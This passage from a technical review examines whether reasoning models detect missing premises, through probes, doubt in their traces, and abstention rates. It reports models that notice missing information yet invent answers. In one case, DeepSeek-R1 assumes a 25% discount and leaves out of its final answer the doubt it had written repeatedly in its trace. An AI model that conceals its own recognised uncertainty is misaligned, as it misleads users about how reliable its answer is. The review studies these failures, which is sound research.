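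If simple features of the question predict the outcome as well as the activations do, the probe's accuracy doesn't show that it detects the model's knowledge. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, tested this on Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter looped model, which passes each token through the same 48 layers four times. Each question gave a few facts and rules and asked whether a statement was true, false or unknown. Kirin used the activations over the first 48 tokens of reasoning to predict whether the final answer would be right, excluding answers that had already stated a conclusion.

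In the first test, the activations had an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for a baseline using the model's confidence in its own tokens. For a second set of 1,164 questions, Kirin added simple facts about each question to the baseline, including the prompt's length, the number of proof steps and which option was correct. The baseline then did as well as the activations. Including the correct option makes this a demanding control, since nobody would have that information for a new question.

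In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) measured how much activations add to the other evidence available once a model has answered. Their baseline combined the prompt, the answer's text and format, token probabilities and agreement between repeated samples. One task required models to recall identifiers from cybersecurity catalogues, and an error was an identifier that didn't exist. The other task was multiple choice. The table gives AUROC for predicting whether answers were right.

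| Task and model | Baseline | Activations alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, second set, Ouro-RLTT (Kirin) | 0.681 | 0.683 | 0.734 |
| Identifiers, Qwen2.5-7B (Li and colleagues) | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 |
| Identifiers, Llama-3.1-8B (Li and colleagues) | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen2.5-7B (Li and colleagues) | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 |
| Multiple choice, Llama-3.1-8B (Li and colleagues) | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 |

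The probe for invented identifiers added almost nothing to the baseline, despite its high AUROC of 0.944. The multiple-choice gains were larger, partly because the baseline was weaker. When Li and colleagues added Llama's full response to the baseline, the gain from activations fell from 0.060 to 0.039. On the logic questions, the confidence interval for the gain included zero.

Comparing different questions can't fully establish whether a probe detects that the model is going wrong or that the question is hard. Kirin therefore also compared pairs of answers to the same question, one right and one wrong. The probe scored the right answer higher in 74% of 73 pairs, while the baseline did so in 52%, so the probe was detecting something besides difficulty. But a simple classifier that used the words in the prompt and the same 48 tokens scored 75%. The probe also did well mainly on pairs in which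 the wrong answer came sooner, which suggests that it was detecting signs of haste. On GSM8K, the probe scored 53%, which is consistent with chance.

Two other studies also find that much of the apparent signal in activations can be obtained from the model's output confidence or from the prompt. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, found that controlling for output confidence removed 60.3% of the raw signal from activation probes, on average across 14 models. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that activations improved predictions of correctness over prompt features by at most about three percentage points, which was within the noise.

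All of these studies are about predicting errors, not detecting missing premises. But the same criticism applies to probes for answerability, especially since *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* recovered answerability from surface features.

### A direction that predicts success before answering

Activations have a clearer advantage when the questions change. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) recorded a model's activations at the last token of each trivia question. They then computed a difference-in-means direction between the questions the model went on to answer correctly and those it got wrong. They tested six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Their main baseline was a classifier that used a general-purpose numerical summary of the question's text, without the model's activations.

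The text classifier did better than the direction on additional trivia questions for five of the six models, but the direction usually did better on new topics. When the models had to say which country a city is in, for example, the direction's AUROC ranged from 0.73 to 0.88 and the text classifier's from 0.66 to 0.71. The text classifier had probably learned which trivia topics are hard for a model, which was of little use for questions about cities.

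The direction scored only 0.50 to 0.60 on GSM8K but 0.78 to 0.86 on sums such as "What is 5 plus 2?" The difficulty therefore seems to come from multi-step problems, not from numbers alone. Researchers make many of their missing-premise questions from such problems. Before a model has taken the first step, its activations may contain little about how the solution will go.

Some models replied "I don't know" to some questions, although the prompt told them to answer in a set format. These questions scored at the low end of the direction, generally below questions the models answered wrongly. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that the direction may represent confidence, but they counted "I don't know" as a wrong answer when computing it, so some of this pattern comes from their method. Even if the direction does represent confidence, a low score could mean either that the model can't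 recall a birth year or that the question doesn't specify whose birth year is meant.

### Why missing information and uncertainty need separate labels

A model can be unsure of its answer to a complete question, such as an olympiad problem, yet confident of its answer to one that lacks information, such as 900 metres for the shortened James problem. If a researcher trains a probe on underdetermined questions and easy complete ones, the two groups differ both in whether information is missing and in how confident the model is. A probe that has learned only to predict when the model will probably be wrong would then seem to detect missing information.

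Models often confuse questions that lack information with questions that are too hard for them. Ren and colleagues told 18 models to answer each question or reply "Data Uncertain" if it lacked information and "Model Uncertain" if it was complete but too hard, then calculated an F1 score for each label. On maths, the non-reasoning version of Qwen3-235B scored 84.8 for "Model Uncertain", while the reasoning version scored 0.0, which means it never used that label correctly. Their "Data Uncertain" scores were close, at 70.4 and 68.1. Ren and colleagues suggest that training for strong reasoning may teach a model to expect a solution, so that it attributes its failures to the question. Not all reasoning models have this problem, since GPT-5 mini scored 89.5 for "Model Uncertain".

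In the benchmark's maths section, the unanswerable questions are Fan and colleagues' damaged grade-school and competition problems, while the answerable ones are olympiad problems. A model could often choose the right label from a problem's apparent difficulty alone, and so could a probe trained on these questions.

Another complication with ambiguous questions is that a probe may find no sign of ambiguity because the model lacks information about the second reading. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) separates ambiguity in the world from ambiguity that a given model can detect. Its example is a question whose answer depends on which version of a film the user means. A model that has information about only the 2016 film has one possible answer, Scarlett Johansson, and no reason to be uncertain. This is much less of a concern for missing premises, where the gap is visible in the text.

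Researchers also need to record whether the model abstained. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* argues that the late activations must encode a decision to refuse, because they produce it. A model doesn't have to represent whether its answer is correct, since that also depends on the world. By this reasoning, a probe on late activations can predict abstention without showing that the model abstained because information was missing.

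### Matched pairs, transfer and steering

Researchers who use probes have three main replies to the objection that probes measure superficial cues. One is to compare questions that differ in a single element, as Itai and colleagues did with the film *Casino Royale*. This removes differences in topic and style, but the clear question still contains a year that the ambiguous one lacks, so a probe that responds to the year would also distinguish the two questions.

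A probe's success on a second dataset is evidence against some superficial cues, but other simple cues carry over between datasets. A probe that Heindrich and colleagues trained on SQuAD passages also did well on equations with an undefined variable, which the length or style of the passages could hardly explain. But in "n = 17, u = 38, n × t = ", the letter t first appears in the final expression, and deleting the sentence about the 60 metres from the James problem leaves the word "metres" only in the question. In both cases, a probe could respond to a term with no earlier mention without representing what the question requires.

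Transfer also depends heavily on the training data. When Heindrich and colleagues trained on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about passages, the results could be considerably worse. They note that BoolQ's unanswerable items represent only one kind of unanswerability, because they all pair a question with the passage from a similar item.

The remaining reply is that steering along an answerability direction changes whether the model abstains, which a word count couldn't do. But Itai and colleagues' ambiguity direction also affected answers about invented entities, so such a direction may control abstention in general rather than represent missing information. A predictive direction may also have no useful effect. Kirin tried seven ways of choosing a steering direction, several based on probes for correctness, and none consistently helped the model answer correctly.

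### Controls for an answerability probe

Existing studies of answerability use some of these controls, but a convincing probe would need to pass nearly all of them:

- Ask two questions about the same story. "James runs 3 sprints 3 times a week" settles how many sprints he runs in a week but not how many metres. Because the premises are identical, the probe can't rely on their length or on how many numbers they contain.
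- Delete something from the answerable problems too. If a problem mentions James's age, removing it takes away a number without affecting the answer. Some complete problems should also introduce a new word in the question, such as "distance".
- Train a text classifier on the same questions, add the model's output confidence, and report how much the activations improve on both. A probe on another model's activations would then show whether any remaining signal is private, although a shared signal could still reflect real recognition.
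- Include complete questions that the model gets wrong. A probe for missing information should score them like other complete questions.
- Fix the threshold in advance and test on a new dataset, with a kind of missing information that the training questions didn't include.
- Compare several responses to one underdetermined question, some of which abstain. The activations at the end of the prompt are the same for all of them, so the probe has to use the start of the trace, before any doubt appears in the text. A classifier of the same words provides the baseline.
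- Erase the direction in the middle layers while the model runs. Abstention on underdetermined questions should fall, while abstention on unfamiliar entities and accuracy on complete questions should barely change. Erasing a random direction should have little effect on any of them.

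## When and how often doubt about the question appears in the trace

Doubt in a trace should be easier to find than a signal in the activations, because the model has written it down. But researchers still have to decide which sentences count as doubt about the question. Fan and colleagues split each trace into steps at the blank lines and showed the steps to GPT-4o one at a time. GPT-4o had to say, yes or no, whether the step raised the possibility that the answer depends on some unspecified condition. They took the majority of three votes on each step, then recorded the share of traces with at least one doubtful step and the average position of the first one. (Their appendix describes a slightly different procedure, in which they searched for the first doubtful step three times and took the median, because GPT-4o's verdicts were "not very stable".)

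The table gives their results on GSM8K problems with one number removed.

| Model | Traces with doubt | First doubtful step | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5% | 2.0 | 16.5% |
| Qwen 32B, trained on R1's outputs | 83.3% | 3.9 | 24.6% |
| s1.1-32B | 100% | 1.6 | 16.0% |

A fourth model, QwQ-32B, expressed doubt in 99.6% of its traces, at step 1.8 on average. On the 50 formulas with undefined variables, all four models expressed doubt every time, but R1 abstained on only 6% and QwQ on none.

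By this measure, the traces nearly always expressed doubt that the question was complete, and did so almost at once. R1 wrote 54 steps on average for the altered GSM8K problems, so its first doubt came in the first 4% of the trace. R1 abstained far more often when the defect was obvious, on 84.3% of the problems whose question belonged to a different story but only 3.8% of the damaged competition problems. Fan and colleagues don't report how often its traces contained doubt on either set.

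### One trace from doubt to answer

Fan and colleagues print much of one R1 trace, which runs to about 38 paragraphs. In the problem, Kyle paid $19.50 for a book that was last year's best-seller, and R1 has to find the original price.

In its first paragraph, R1 wrote that the book might have been on sale. The second paragraph states that the problem gives no discount percentage and includes a question about how anyone could calculate the price without one. Two paragraphs later, R1 quoted the question in full and concluded that the original price was impossible to determine without more information.

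The trace could have ended there, but R1 went on to generate guesses about what the user had in mind. One was that an earlier question in the same set had given the discount, and another was that this was a trick question and the price had never changed. R1 then quoted the question again, set up an equation with an unknown price P, and tried a 20% discount as an example. Many paragraphs later, it raised the possibility that the user lived in a country where prices include tax. It finally settled on $26, which it called the most plausible answer "even though it's based on an assumption" of a 25% discount.

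In the final answer, R1 calls 25% a common assumption for last year's best-sellers but doesn't mention that the problem gives no discount, which it had written several times in the trace. The guess matches the original GSM8K problem, where the discount is 25% and the answer is $26, so R1 may have memorized the problem from its training data.

Other traces contain wilder guesses about what the user meant. Given the meaningless formula ((γ)) + Ξ, s1.1 wrote more than 70 paragraphs and answered 63, because gamma stands for 3 and xi for 60 in the Greek numeral system. In a limited look at failures, Tsvilodub and colleagues found that models tend to fill a gap in the question with a typical number, such as a common size for a student body. People may instead draw on their own circumstances, such as by naming their own country's prime minister when asked who the prime minister is.

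### Longer traces and more speculation

This guessing makes responses longer. R1 averaged 3,246 tokens on the altered GSM8K problems and 1,226 on the originals, and the Qwen model trained on R1's outputs averaged 2,302 and 519. GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model, wrote about 200 tokens on both sets and abstained on 46.9% of the altered problems. A long trace doesn't have to end in an unsupported answer, however. OpenAI's o1 also wrote more on the altered problems (838 tokens against 348), but it abstained on 55.7% of them, the highest rate of any model in the comparison.

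Fan and colleagues also counted words associated with hesitation. A longer response will contain more of these words anyway, so the last two columns of this table show R1's average counts divided by its average response length.

| Words | Count, altered | Count, original | Per 1,000 tokens, altered | Per 1,000 tokens, original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "perhaps", "maybe", "might" | 44.7 | 4.3 | 13.8 | 3.5 |
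| "alternatively" | 16.9 | 1.7 | 5.2 | 1.4 |
| "wait" | 14.4 | 3.5 | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| "check" | 3.8 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 2.0 |

Relative to trace length, "maybe" and "alternatively" became about four times as common, "wait" became about 50% more common, and "check" became rarer. This fits the trace about Kyle's book, where R1 mostly considered what the question might mean and did little checking of arithmetic. It also suggests that "maybe" would be a better clue to a missing premise than "wait", at least for R1 on grade-school problems.

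The evidence on repetition is weaker. Fan and colleagues converted each step of s1.1's responses into a numerical summary of its meaning and compared every pair of steps. The average similarity was only slightly higher on altered problems (0.50) than on the originals (0.45). They included only responses with more than 50 steps. Because s1.1 averaged 29 steps on the originals, the answers to complete problems in this comparison were unusually long and may already have been repetitive.

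### Newer measurements with stricter definitions

Fan and colleagues measured doubt in four models, all from early 2025. Later studies have found much lower rates, but they also defined doubt differently and used different questions.

*Beyond Solving Math Quiz* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) deleted premises from competition problems and examined the traces of R1 and Qwen3-plus in cases where the model failed to ask for the missing information. A judge applied two tests to each trace. A trace passed the looser test if the model reflected on the gap, and simply assuming a value for the missing premise counted. It passed the stricter test if the model recognised a need for clarification. R1 passed the looser test in about three-quarters of these traces and the stricter one in less than a quarter.

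Gu and colleagues had a judge read each response as a whole and decide whether the model had detected the missing conditions. Their questions came from Fan and colleagues' datasets and from four parts of AbstentionBench, including medical and history questions.

| Study and model | What counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues, R1 | Any step that suggests an unspecified condition | 95.5% |
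| Huang and colleagues, R1 | Reflecting on the gap, including by filling it | 74–77% |
| Huang and colleagues, R1 | Recognising a need to ask | 21–24% |
| Gu and colleagues, Qwen 14B trained on R1's outputs | Detecting missing conditions, judged on the whole response | 45.3% |
| Gu and colleagues, Qwen3-30B-Thinking | The same | 52.9% |

These rates can't show whether newer models notice missing information less often. Huang and colleagues excluded every case in which the model asked for it, and their judge read only the first ten steps of long traces. Gu and colleagues' questions go well beyond grade-school maths. Their judge was also told that each question lacked information, which makes relevant remarks easier to recognise but could bias the judge towards finding them. It agreed with human labels on 95.67% of 300 responses, although the annotators' guidelines were similar to the judge's.

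The comparison within Huang and colleagues' study is more informative because it applies different definitions to the same traces. A model that writes "suppose each sprint is 100 metres" has responded to the gap but may never have written that the length was missing. The difference was even larger when they deleted the question and left only the premises, as in "A bicycle is traveling at 20 feet per minute." In the failed cases, 95 to 98% of traces dealt with the gap, typically by inventing a question to answer, but only 1 to 5% recognised a need to ask what the user wanted.

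Some traces contain no doubt. In one example from *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a model calculating the savings on an appliance uses a $9.99 handling charge that the problem never mentions. The printed part of the trace shows no hesitation. In another example, the problem uses the symbol ⊗ without defining it. The model writes that the problem may lack sufficient information, then considers whether ⊗ might be associative, and keeps going back to the wording without reaching a conclusion.

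Liu and colleagues also interrupted traces and asked for an immediate answer. When a model had used up its limit of 10,000 tokens without finishing, they stopped the trace at each "wait". In more than half of these traces, the model correctly abstained at one or more stops. This is a generous test, because a trace with dozens of stops gives the model dozens of chances to abstain. The models could also often explain what was wrong with the question, but the prompt for that explanation already stated that the question was unanswerable.

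### When people and models find the gap

Tsvilodub and colleagues compared the time people spent on underdetermined questions with the length of models' traces. They recruited 126 people and kept the 83 who passed an attention check. Each participant judged six questions and, after each judgement, typed either the answer or what was missing.

Participants took about the same time on answerable and unanswerable questions. The estimated difference was 3%, and the 95% interval excludes a difference of more than about 21% in either direction. On maths, they were slightly faster when the question was unanswerable. They spent about 39% longer on hard answerable maths problems than on unanswerable ones, and the difficulty of an unanswerable problem made no clear difference to their time, as one would expect if people stop working once they find what is missing. However, response time measures reasoning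 only indirectly, and it includes time spent typing.

The prompt included a warning that information might be missing and an instruction to stop reasoning as soon as the models found that it was. Even so, four of the models wrote an average of 1,261 tokens on unanswerable questions, 20% more than the 1,055 they wrote on answerable ones. Fan and colleagues found a much larger excess, but they used different prompts, models and questions.

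Tsvilodub and colleagues split each trace into sentences and had a judge label those that mention missing or ambiguous information. The first such sentence came within about the first quarter of the trace, and much of the text after it may have been unnecessary. They later built a training reward around this point. Their judge's instructions are stricter than Fan and colleagues' and exclude general hedging, remarks about being stuck, plans to check for missing information, and assumptions that the model makes without noting that a fact is missing.

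The judge's mistakes could make doubt seem to appear earlier than it does. On more than 700 hand-labelled sentences from one model, the judge had a balanced accuracy of 0.87, the average of its accuracy on sentences that mention missing information and on those that don't. If it wrongly flagged 13% of ordinary sentences, the first false alarm would come at about the eighth sentence on average, well inside the first quarter of a 60-sentence trace. The true false-alarm rate could be lower, since balanced accuracy doesn't separate the errors on the two kinds of sentence.

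Signs that a problem is unanswerable emerge more gradually in activations. Liu and colleagues trained probes to tell answerable from unanswerable problems using activations from inside the traces. The problems came in pairs from SUM, a dataset of damaged competition problems by Song and colleagues. The probes' accuracy rose steadily through the trace and passed 80% by the end for most of the five models. Some of this rise could come from doubt the model had already written down, and some from gaps that only become visible after several steps of working.

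### Doubt about the work and doubt about the question

A reasoning trace can express doubt about the model's own work ("I may have made a mistake") or about the question ("the question lacks a fact"). Most of the categories researchers use to label traces concern the model's own work.

| Kind of doubt | Example | What it is about |
|---|---|---|
| Self-correction | "Wait, I made a mistake earlier" | The working |
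| Self-checking | "Is 3 × 3 × 60 really 540?" | The working |
| Uncertain knowledge | "I think it's the latter, but I'm not entirely sure" | What the model knows |
| Uncertain meaning | "Does 'original price' mean before tax?" | The question, though rereading may settle it |
| Missing information | "No sprint length is given" | The question |
| Need to ask | "I should ask how long each sprint is" | The question and how to respond |

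*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) separates self-checking from uncertainty about what the model knows. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) has separate labels for voicing doubt, correcting an error and verifying a result. Neither scheme has a category for a missing premise. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) comes closer, with one label for noting ambiguity or uncertainty and another for recognising the limits of what can be determined from the given information.

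Models often express doubt about their working on ordinary problems. *Thought Anchors* (2025) classifies 14.0% of the sentences in its maths traces as "uncertainty management", which includes confusion and backtracking but not routine checks. How much doubt a model expresses also depends on its training. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) finds that one training method sharply reduces expressions such as "wait", "hmm" and "maybe" in maths traces. Fan and colleagues made another model's responses much longer by training it on just 50 responses from R1. Two models may therefore differ in how often they write "wait" for reasons unrelated to how often they notice a missing premise.

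Huang and colleagues counted the steps containing "wait", "but", "check" or "alternative". Under one of their two prompts, Qwen3-plus averaged 84.5 such steps on problems with a missing premise and 87.4 on complete problems, so the count would not have shown which problems were missing a premise.

Fan and colleagues used their judge to check specifically for doubt about unspecified conditions, so it should have ignored most self-checking. But a single flagged step was enough to count the whole trace as doubtful, which makes the measure sensitive to small error rates. R1's traces had about 21 steps on complete GSM8K problems and 54 on altered ones. If the judge wrongly flagged 2% of steps, independently of one another, about 35% of traces on complete problems and 66% of those on altered problems would contain at least one false alarm.

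Rare random errors can't explain why R1's first doubt came around step 2, since at that rate the first false alarm would usually come much later. A systematic error could explain it, because traces often begin by restating the problem and listing what the solution requires, and the judge saw each paragraph without the question. The judge might label a sentence such as "to get the total, I need the length of each sprint" as doubt about an unspecified condition even if the problem gives the length as 60 metres.

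Applying the same measure to complete problems would show how often models express doubt when nothing is missing. Fan et al., Gu et al. and Huang et al. don't report this rate. Tsvilodub et al. don't say how often their judge found a mention of missing information in traces on answerable questions.

*Revisiting Overthinking in Long Chain-of-Thought from the Perspective of Self-Doubt* (Peng, Ding and colleagues, 2025) provides the nearest available baseline. It used the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model as Fan and colleagues, and a judge marked traces that were unnecessarily long and repeatedly verified something already correct. On complete problems, the judge marked 5.9% of traces on GSM8K and 62% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Fan and colleagues found doubt in 83.3% of the same model's traces on altered GSM8K problems, so habitual rechecking probably explains little of that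 rate. The comparison is imperfect because a single doubtful remark is enough for a trace to count under Fan and colleagues' rule but not under the baseline's. On competition problems, a loose definition of doubt would be much more likely to count habitual rechecking as doubt about the question.

Prompts can also produce doubt. When Peng and colleagues told the model to check first for missing information, the share of complete GSM8K traces with repeated rechecking rose from 5.9% to 17.2%. Tsvilodub and colleagues used a similar warning, so the prompt may have caused some of the early remarks in their traces.

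The missing comparison would be easy to make for GSM8K, because Fan and colleagues could run the same judge on the traces for the original problems. They already had these, since they measured the traces' length.

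## How often recognised missing information fails to change the answer

On grade-school problems with one number removed, DeepSeek-R1 expressed doubt in 95.5% of its traces but abstained on only 16.5% of the problems. Gu and colleagues directly studied whether models that notice missing information go on to abstain. The table gives their detection and abstention rates for two reasoning models before any training on missing premises. "Abstention given detection" counts only the questions where the model detected a missing premise. The last three rows follow from the first two by subtraction.

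| | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 45.3% | 52.9% |
| Overall abstention rate | 18.6% | 21.1% |
| Abstention given detection | 41.1% | 40.0% |
| Answered despite detection | 26.7% | 31.8% |
| Answered without detection | 54.7% | 47.1% |
| Share of unsupported answers that followed a detection | 33% | 40% |

Out of every 100 questions, the DeepSeek model recognised that information was missing in about 45 and abstained on about 19, so it answered about 27 despite recognising the gap. These make up 33% of the questions on which it failed to abstain (26.7 / 81.4). For Qwen, the share is 40% (31.8 / 78.9).

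Both models still answered in about three of every five cases where they had noticed that information was missing. But most of their unsupported answers came with no visible sign that they had noticed. Even if the models had abstained every time they noticed a gap, they would still have answered about half of the incomplete questions. They answered all of the complete questions and got 91.8% and 97.5% of them right.

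The subtraction assumes that every abstention includes a detection. Gu and colleagues had five annotators check 200 abstaining responses, and all 200 identified the missing condition. This is unsurprising, because the judge reads the final answer as well as the trace, and an abstention usually mentions what is missing. Any exceptions would raise the share of visible failures, because more of the detections would belong to questions the model answered. If a tenth of the DeepSeek model's abstentions had no detection, its share would rise from 33% to 35%.

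Errors by the judge matter more. Its labels differed from human labels on 4.3% of responses. If all those errors were in the same direction, the share of failures with visible recognition could be from 28% to 38% for the DeepSeek model and from 35% to 46% for Qwen.

### Why the share is so much higher in other work

The same subtraction on Fan and colleagues' figures for DeepSeek-R1 gives a much higher share. R1 failed to abstain on 83.5% of the problems, including at least 79.0% of all problems where its reasoning also contained a step expressing doubt. That is about 95% of its failures, compared with 33% and 40% here.

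Much of the difference probably comes from what each study counted as recognition. Fan and colleagues accepted a single step expressing doubt, while Gu and colleagues' judge had to find recognition in the response as a whole.

The questions differ too. A missing number in a three-sentence story is easy to spot, while Gu and colleagues also used questions on history, graduate-level science and medical diagnosis. Their DeepSeek model is a 14-billion-parameter one trained on R1's outputs, not R1 itself. The judges also received different inputs, since Fan and colleagues gave theirs one step at a time without the question. The 33% and 40% are best read as estimates of clear recognition on a mixed set of questions. They would underestimate how often a trace contains any hint of doubt.

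### A prompt that says what to do

Gu and colleagues also tried a prompt from Peng and colleagues' work on the same two models. It tells the model to check first whether it has all the information it needs, and to say so if it doesn't. Detection of missing information rose to 56.5% of cases for the DeepSeek model and 72.8% for Qwen. The share of those detected cases in which the model abstained rose much further, from 41.1% to 93.3% for DeepSeek and from 40.0% to 90.4% for Qwen. On complete questions, the models still answered at least 98.8% of the time, although their accuracy fell by about three points.

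Without any training, an instruction in the prompt was enough to make both models act on nearly all the missing information they detected. Most of the remaining failures were cases where the model didn't detect that anything was missing. Only 8% of the DeepSeek model's remaining failures and 20% of Qwen's included a detection.

### Three ways a response can end

Liu and colleagues gave their models a similar instruction from the start, telling them to make no additional assumptions and to reply "I don't know", with a reason, if a problem lacked information or had no solution. They sorted responses to SUM's damaged competition problems into three types: correct abstentions; "hallucinated answers", in which the model made up whatever was missing; and "cognitive fixation", in which the model was still reasoning when it reached the 10,000-token limit.

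| Model | Abstained | Invented an answer | Didn't finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9% | 27.8% | 55.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1% | 25.0% | 53.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 36.9% | 25.0% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% | 16.6% | 36.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.2% | 17.9% | 27.8% |

All five models ran out of tokens more often than they gave an unsupported answer. With a higher limit, some of the unfinished traces would presumably have ended in an abstention and others in a guess. On UMWP, a set of simpler word problems, R1-Distill-Llama-8B failed to finish only 16.0% of the time but invented an answer 53.3% of the time, while the two Qwen3 models almost always finished and abstained on 80% or more. A low abstention rate can therefore result mainly from unfinished traces on hard problems and from invented answers on easier ones.

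### Interrupting the trace

When Liu and colleagues interrupted unfinished traces and forced an answer, more than half of the traces produced "I don't know" at least once. They also forced an answer at each paragraph break in traces that had ended in an invented answer. A notable share of these traces produced "I don't know" too, and the share grew with model size.

A model whose reasoning is interrupted many times may reply at least once by chance that information is missing. Suppose it has an independent 5% chance of giving that reply at each stop, whatever it has recognised. Over 30 stops, the chance of at least one such reply is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. Ruling out chance would require interrupting traces on answerable questions equally often and counting the same reply.

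Another experiment by Liu and colleagues avoids this problem. They forced R1-Distill-Llama-8B to answer at a single point in the trace, chosen because a probe judged the question unanswerable there. The model replied "I don't know" 30.1% of the time, which is higher than its final abstention rate of 16.9% but far too low to show that it usually reaches the right verdict and then abandons it.

To guard against lucky replies, Liu and colleagues also asked the models at each stop why the question was unanswerable. Because that request reveals that the question is unanswerable, a correct explanation shows only that a model can find a flaw once it knows there is one. As a control, they could have asked the same thing about complete problems to see how often the models made up a flaw.

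### Probes that read the whole trace

The other evidence for hidden recognition comes from probes. In each layer of a language model, an operation called attention brings in information from earlier tokens. Liu and colleagues trained a linear probe for each layer on the output of this operation, before the model adds it to its other activations. They used 2,000 pairs of answerable and unanswerable SUM problems and sampled activations from 1,000 tokens in each trace. To classify a new question partway through its trace, they averaged the probe's predictions over all the tokens so far.

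The probes became more accurate as the traces went on, mostly exceeding 80% by the end. Over complete traces, the best layer's AUROC was between 0.879 and 0.936 on SUM. The same probes scored 0.871 to 0.970 on UMWP, which they hadn't been trained on, so they were probably not relying on quirks of how o3-mini rewrote the SUM problems.

The probes' success on a second dataset doesn't rule out that they were detecting doubt the models had already written. Attention carries information from those words forward to later tokens. Written doubt looks much the same on SUM and UMWP, so a probe that relied on it would transfer well.

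To check for this, researchers could score the probe only on tokens before the first written doubt, or run a text classifier on the same part of the trace. Liu and colleagues did neither, so their probe results are weaker evidence of unspoken recognition than results from activations at the end of the question.

### Low confidence in "I don't know"

If the models do recognise the flaw, something must stop them from acting on it. Liu and colleagues looked at how confident the models were when an interruption produced "I don't know". They took the probability of the most likely token at each step of that reply and calculated the geometric mean:

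C = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

For three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, C is the cube root of their product, 0.504, or about 0.80. Traces that ended in an invented answer or didn't finish had lower confidence than traces that ended in abstention, and "I don't know" came up at fewer of their stops.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the models recognise the problem but lack the confidence to abstain. The data fit that explanation, but also a simpler one. A trace that will end in abstention will produce "I don't know" more often and with more confidence along the way, just as a trace that will end in 900 metres will produce "900". The measurement shows how strongly the model is inclined to abstain, but not whether it has recognised the problem.

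### A probe that triggers an instruction

Liu and colleagues used their probe to build a remedy that requires no retraining. The probe checks the trace at the end of each segment, for example at a "wait". If the estimated probability that the question is unanswerable passes a threshold, the system inserts an instruction into the trace. The instruction forbids unstated assumptions, mentions "signs that this question may lack sufficient information", and tells the model to stop and reply "I don't know" if its reasoning depends on anything missing. The method can also end the reasoning early.

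| Model | Abstention on SUM, before | After | Accuracy on answerable problems, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9% | 60.9% | 62.0% | 60.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1% | 73.9% | 69.7% | 67.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37.0% | 74.3% | 70.4% | 68.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% | 75.3% | 60.9% | 61.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.2% | 78.2% | 66.6% | 65.0% |

These gains are large, and the loss on answerable problems was at most 2.5 points. R1-Distill-Llama-8B gave the correct reason for 87% of its abstentions with the method and 85% without it, so the method didn't just make it abstain more indiscriminately.

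The method works as a remedy, but it is less clear what it reveals about recognition, because the inserted instruction hints strongly at the verdict. Liu and colleagues forced R1-Distill-Llama-8B to answer just before and just after they inserted the instruction, and the rate of "I don't know" rose from 30.1% to 78.1%. The model may have already recognised that information was missing, or the hint may have led it to re-examine the question.

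Removing parts of the method shows that the instruction accounted for most of its effect. With the instruction but no early exit, R1-Distill-Llama-8B abstained on 43.3% of the problems. With early exit but no instruction, it abstained on 26.1%, and its invented answers rose from 27.8% to 33.4%. Stopping a stuck model early evidently leads it to guess about as often as to abstain.

Liu and colleagues also replaced the probe with a trigger that doesn't need access to activations. At each "wait", they forced an answer and inserted the instruction if that answer was "I don't know". With this trigger, R1-Distill-Llama-8B abstained on 53.1% of the SUM problems, compared with 60.9% with the probe. The probe's advantage was between 4 and 8 points for four of the models and 32 points for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. On UMWP, the trigger did better than the probe for Qwen3-8B (91.3% against 87.3%), but it reduced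 accuracy on answerable problems more. For most of these models, much of the benefit is available without the probe, by using the answers they give when interrupted.

An experiment that adds the instruction to every trace, regardless of the probe's output, is still missing. If abstention rose as much and accuracy on answerable problems didn't fall, the probe would be unnecessary. *Knowing When Not to Answer* reports a comparable test, using a probe that replaced the model's reply with a fixed abstention. With the probe at its best threshold, a Qwen model handled 60.3% of all questions correctly, counting both answerable and unanswerable ones, and a Granite model handled 54.9%. When the models were simply prompted to abstain when necessary, the figures were 63.6% and 61.1%. At that threshold, the probe also made the Qwen model abstain on 47.5% of answerable questions. These results suggest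 that a plain prompt is the baseline to beat, though they don't directly test Liu and colleagues' method, which leaves the final decision to the model.

### Abstention in current frontier models

Apart from DeepSeek-R1, the models above are small or medium-sized. Gu and colleagues also tested larger open and closed models on their underdetermined questions, and abstention rates across the whole group ranged from 18.6% to 41.4%.

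Tong and colleagues tested models on 274 problems with missing or altered premises. They sorted responses into five kinds, scored from 0 for guessing without saying so to 100 for asking for clarification, with 50 for a plain abstention. GPT-5 averaged 20.07 and DeepSeek-R1 averaged 6.20. Every acceptable response scores at least 50, so GPT-5 responded acceptably on at most 40% of the problems and R1 on at most 12%.

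Some of those problems are worded in a way that encourages an answer, though. One defines [n] as the sum of n's factors for any positive integer "less than 10", then asks for [11]. Many people would assume the definition was meant to extend to 11. Another asks for a ratio of tiles without giving the size of the pattern, but states that the answer should be a number.

Newer models can do much better when abstaining is one of the accepted answers. *EarthRecord* (2026) tests AI agents on questions about decades of satellite images, including 12 that can't be answered from the available evidence. Each model attempted those 12 questions three times, and ten models abstained in at least 30 of their 36 runs. However, several of the ten also abstained on many answerable questions.

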